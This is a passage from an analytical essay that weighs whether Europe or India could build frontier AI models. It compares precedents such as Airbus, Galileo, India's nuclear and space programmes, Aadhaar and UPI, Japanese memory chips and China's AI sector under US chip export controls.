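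India's nuclear programme survived even longer restrictions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada stopped helping it build reactors and the US later stopped supplying fuel. Indian engineers completed a reactor of Canadian design and built more than a dozen others based on it. But the restrictions made the programme small and slow. The government had planned for 10 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and had less than 3, and a uranium shortage later forced reactors to run at about half their capacity. The US helped lift most of the restrictions in 2008, partly because it wanted India as an ally and could see that they had not stopped the programme.

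### Aadhaar and UPI

India achieved its greatest recent successes in technology without inventing or copying a frontier product. Aadhaar, the national identity system, issued its first number in 2010 and now covers more than 1.3 billion people. Its builders used existing fingerprint and iris recognition, some of it from foreign suppliers. UPI, a system for instant payments between any two banks, opened in 2016 and handled more than 20 billion payments a month by late 2025.

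Both projects had a buyer from the start. The government used Aadhaar to pay welfare benefits, and Indian banks jointly owned the company that ran UPI. American companies control the main payment apps, with Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe handling about four-fifths of UPI payments, but an Indian organisation sets the rules and customers can switch apps without changing banks. An Indian health service that could run on any of several AI models would give the government similar control.

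### The cases side by side

In the table below, "yes" means the condition helped the project. The last row shows where a European or Indian attempt at the frontier would start.

| Case | Slow-moving target | Mostly one-off cost | Assured buyer | Safe from foreign denial | One decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | yes | partly | partly | no | yes | ahead of Boeing in deliveries after 33 years |
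| Galileo | yes | partly | partly | no | no | works, eight years late |
| CERN | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | leads its field |
| Unidata | no | no | partly | partly | no | collapsed within two years |
| Quaero | no | no | no | yes | no | no rival to Google |
| PARAM | no | no | yes | partly | yes | worked, then India fell behind |
| Cryogenic engine | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | worked after 20 years |
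| Nuclear power | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | works, far smaller than planned |
| Aadhaar and UPI | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | nationwide use |
| Chinese AI models | no | no | partly | no | yes, in each company | months behind the leaders |
| Frontier AI in the EU or India | no | no | no | no | depends on the builder | not yet known |

Decision-making separates the successes from the failures better than any other column. Every project with one decision-maker produced something that worked, and the three without one either failed or came in late. This is weak evidence because the cases are few and famous, and knowing that a project succeeded makes it easy to see firm leadership in it.

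Airbus fits the view that rising costs leave room for only a few producers. Large airliners became so expensive to develop that two main makers remained, and one was European because governments had lent it money for decades. India's cryogenic rocket engine and the EU's Galileo satellite navigation system support the case for building at home, if there is time to wait. Aadhaar and UPI, India's digital identity and payment systems, support the view that adoption matters more.

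The Soviet bloc saved design work by copying IBM's computers but never closed the gap, which is a warning for fast followers. Its governments decided to copy IBM's System/360 around 1969, partly because a Western embargo kept them from buying enough computers. The first copies appeared about seven years after the originals, and copies of IBM's next range were about as late. The bloc's computer makers also had far less contact with foreign engineers and customers than Mistral or Sarvam has.

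The best precedent for bargaining is the CFM56 jet engine. In 1972 the US government stopped General Electric from sharing the core of a bomber engine with the French company Snecma. The French and American presidents settled the matter the following year, with General Electric to build the core in the United States and ship it sealed to France, and Snecma to make other parts. The engine became a bestseller on both Airbus and Boeing aircraft. A similar arrangement in AI would be a European data centre running an American model whose weights the operator could not read. But Snecma brought money and half of the engineering, and each company needed the other for every engine sold.

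### Speed is the weakest point of the comparison

India and Airbus had time to recover from delays because rocket and airliner technology changes slowly. The Russian rocket engine that India wanted was designed in the 1960s, and an engine of the same class was still useful in 2014. Airbus still sells updated versions of an aircraft that entered service in 1988. By contrast, Mistral's lead among open models on one programming test lasted less than three weeks.

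A delay like Galileo's would ruin a frontier AI project. If the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year, a data centre sized for today's frontier that opened five years late would be about 3,000 times too small (5⁵ = 3,125). If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the data centre would still be almost 100 times too small. Works in Progress argues more generally that governments are better at supporting companies in established markets where progress is slow.

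Latecomers can catch up even in a fast-moving industry, however. In the 1970s the capacity of memory chips grew fourfold about every three years, and each generation needed costlier factories. In 1976 the Japanese government and five companies began a four-year research programme costing about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid around two-fifths. The companies shared basic research but competed to make and sell the chips. By the mid-1980s they dominated the world market, and Intel had given up making memory. The Japanese companies had large electronics businesses that used the chips, and banks willing to wait for returns. No European or Indian AI developer has both, and the computing power used by the leading developers is growing much faster than memory-chip capacity did.

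### If costs level off

Supporters of the Airbus comparison can reply that AI progress may eventually slow, as it did for airliners after a period of rapid change, because the leaders cannot expand fivefold a year forever. The Boeing 707 of the late 1950s already flew about as fast as airliners do today. Once speed had stopped improving, Airbus could win customers with lower fuel use, less noise and better prices. A European model that stayed a year behind could similarly become competitive if progress at the frontier slowed.

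This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and better methods could keep models improving even if spending levelled off. A slowdown would also make the project less necessary, because more companies could supply good models and buyers could switch between them.

The Airbus partners benefited from the slowdown because they had never stopped building aircraft. French engineers had worked on the Caravelle and Concorde, and British engineers had designed wings for decades. A country that disbanded its AI teams and waited for costs to stabilize would have to train new teams just when the market became easier to enter.

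### China is the closest comparison

China is also trying to catch up in frontier AI, under tougher restrictions than the EU or India faces. In October 2022 the US barred China from buying the best AI chips, and a year later it extended the ban to the weaker versions Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese models have still stayed only months behind American ones.

The Chinese government mostly helped the country's AI companies indirectly. The hedge fund that owns DeepSeek paid for its research, and Alibaba paid for its own. The government published a national AI plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and its main chip fund has raised nearly $100 billion since 2014. It also keeps out foreign competitors. Because Chinese consumers cannot legally sign up for ChatGPT, Chinese companies could win hundreds of millions of users with models that were not the best in the world.

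India could copy that policy, but only by taking ChatGPT away from its many users there. If the EU copied it, it would break trade commitments and provoke the US government. Neither has companies like Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which have huge cloud or advertising businesses, thousands of engineers and a use for every model they build. China also has far more leading AI researchers than either. The Centre for Future Generations notes that even DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, relied on concentrated computing and talent, while Europe's computing and talent are scattered.

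Companies in the EU and India have some advantages over Chinese ones. They can buy Nvidia's chips legally, and Western banks and armies trust them more. If scarce chips are what keeps China behind, a European company with the same staff and money as Alibaba could be closer to the frontier than Alibaba is.

China's record also varies with the technology, and it is still far behind in chipmaking equipment. Its C919 airliner entered passenger service in 2023 after 15 years of development, and flies with Franco-American engines whose export the US briefly suspended in 2025. Much of the knowledge needed to make airliners and lithography machines stays inside specialised suppliers, so they are hard to copy even though they change more slowly than AI models. AI methods spread more easily, so a follower can get within months of the frontier. However, China has not yet overtaken the American leaders,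 and it has more researchers and larger companies than the EU or India.
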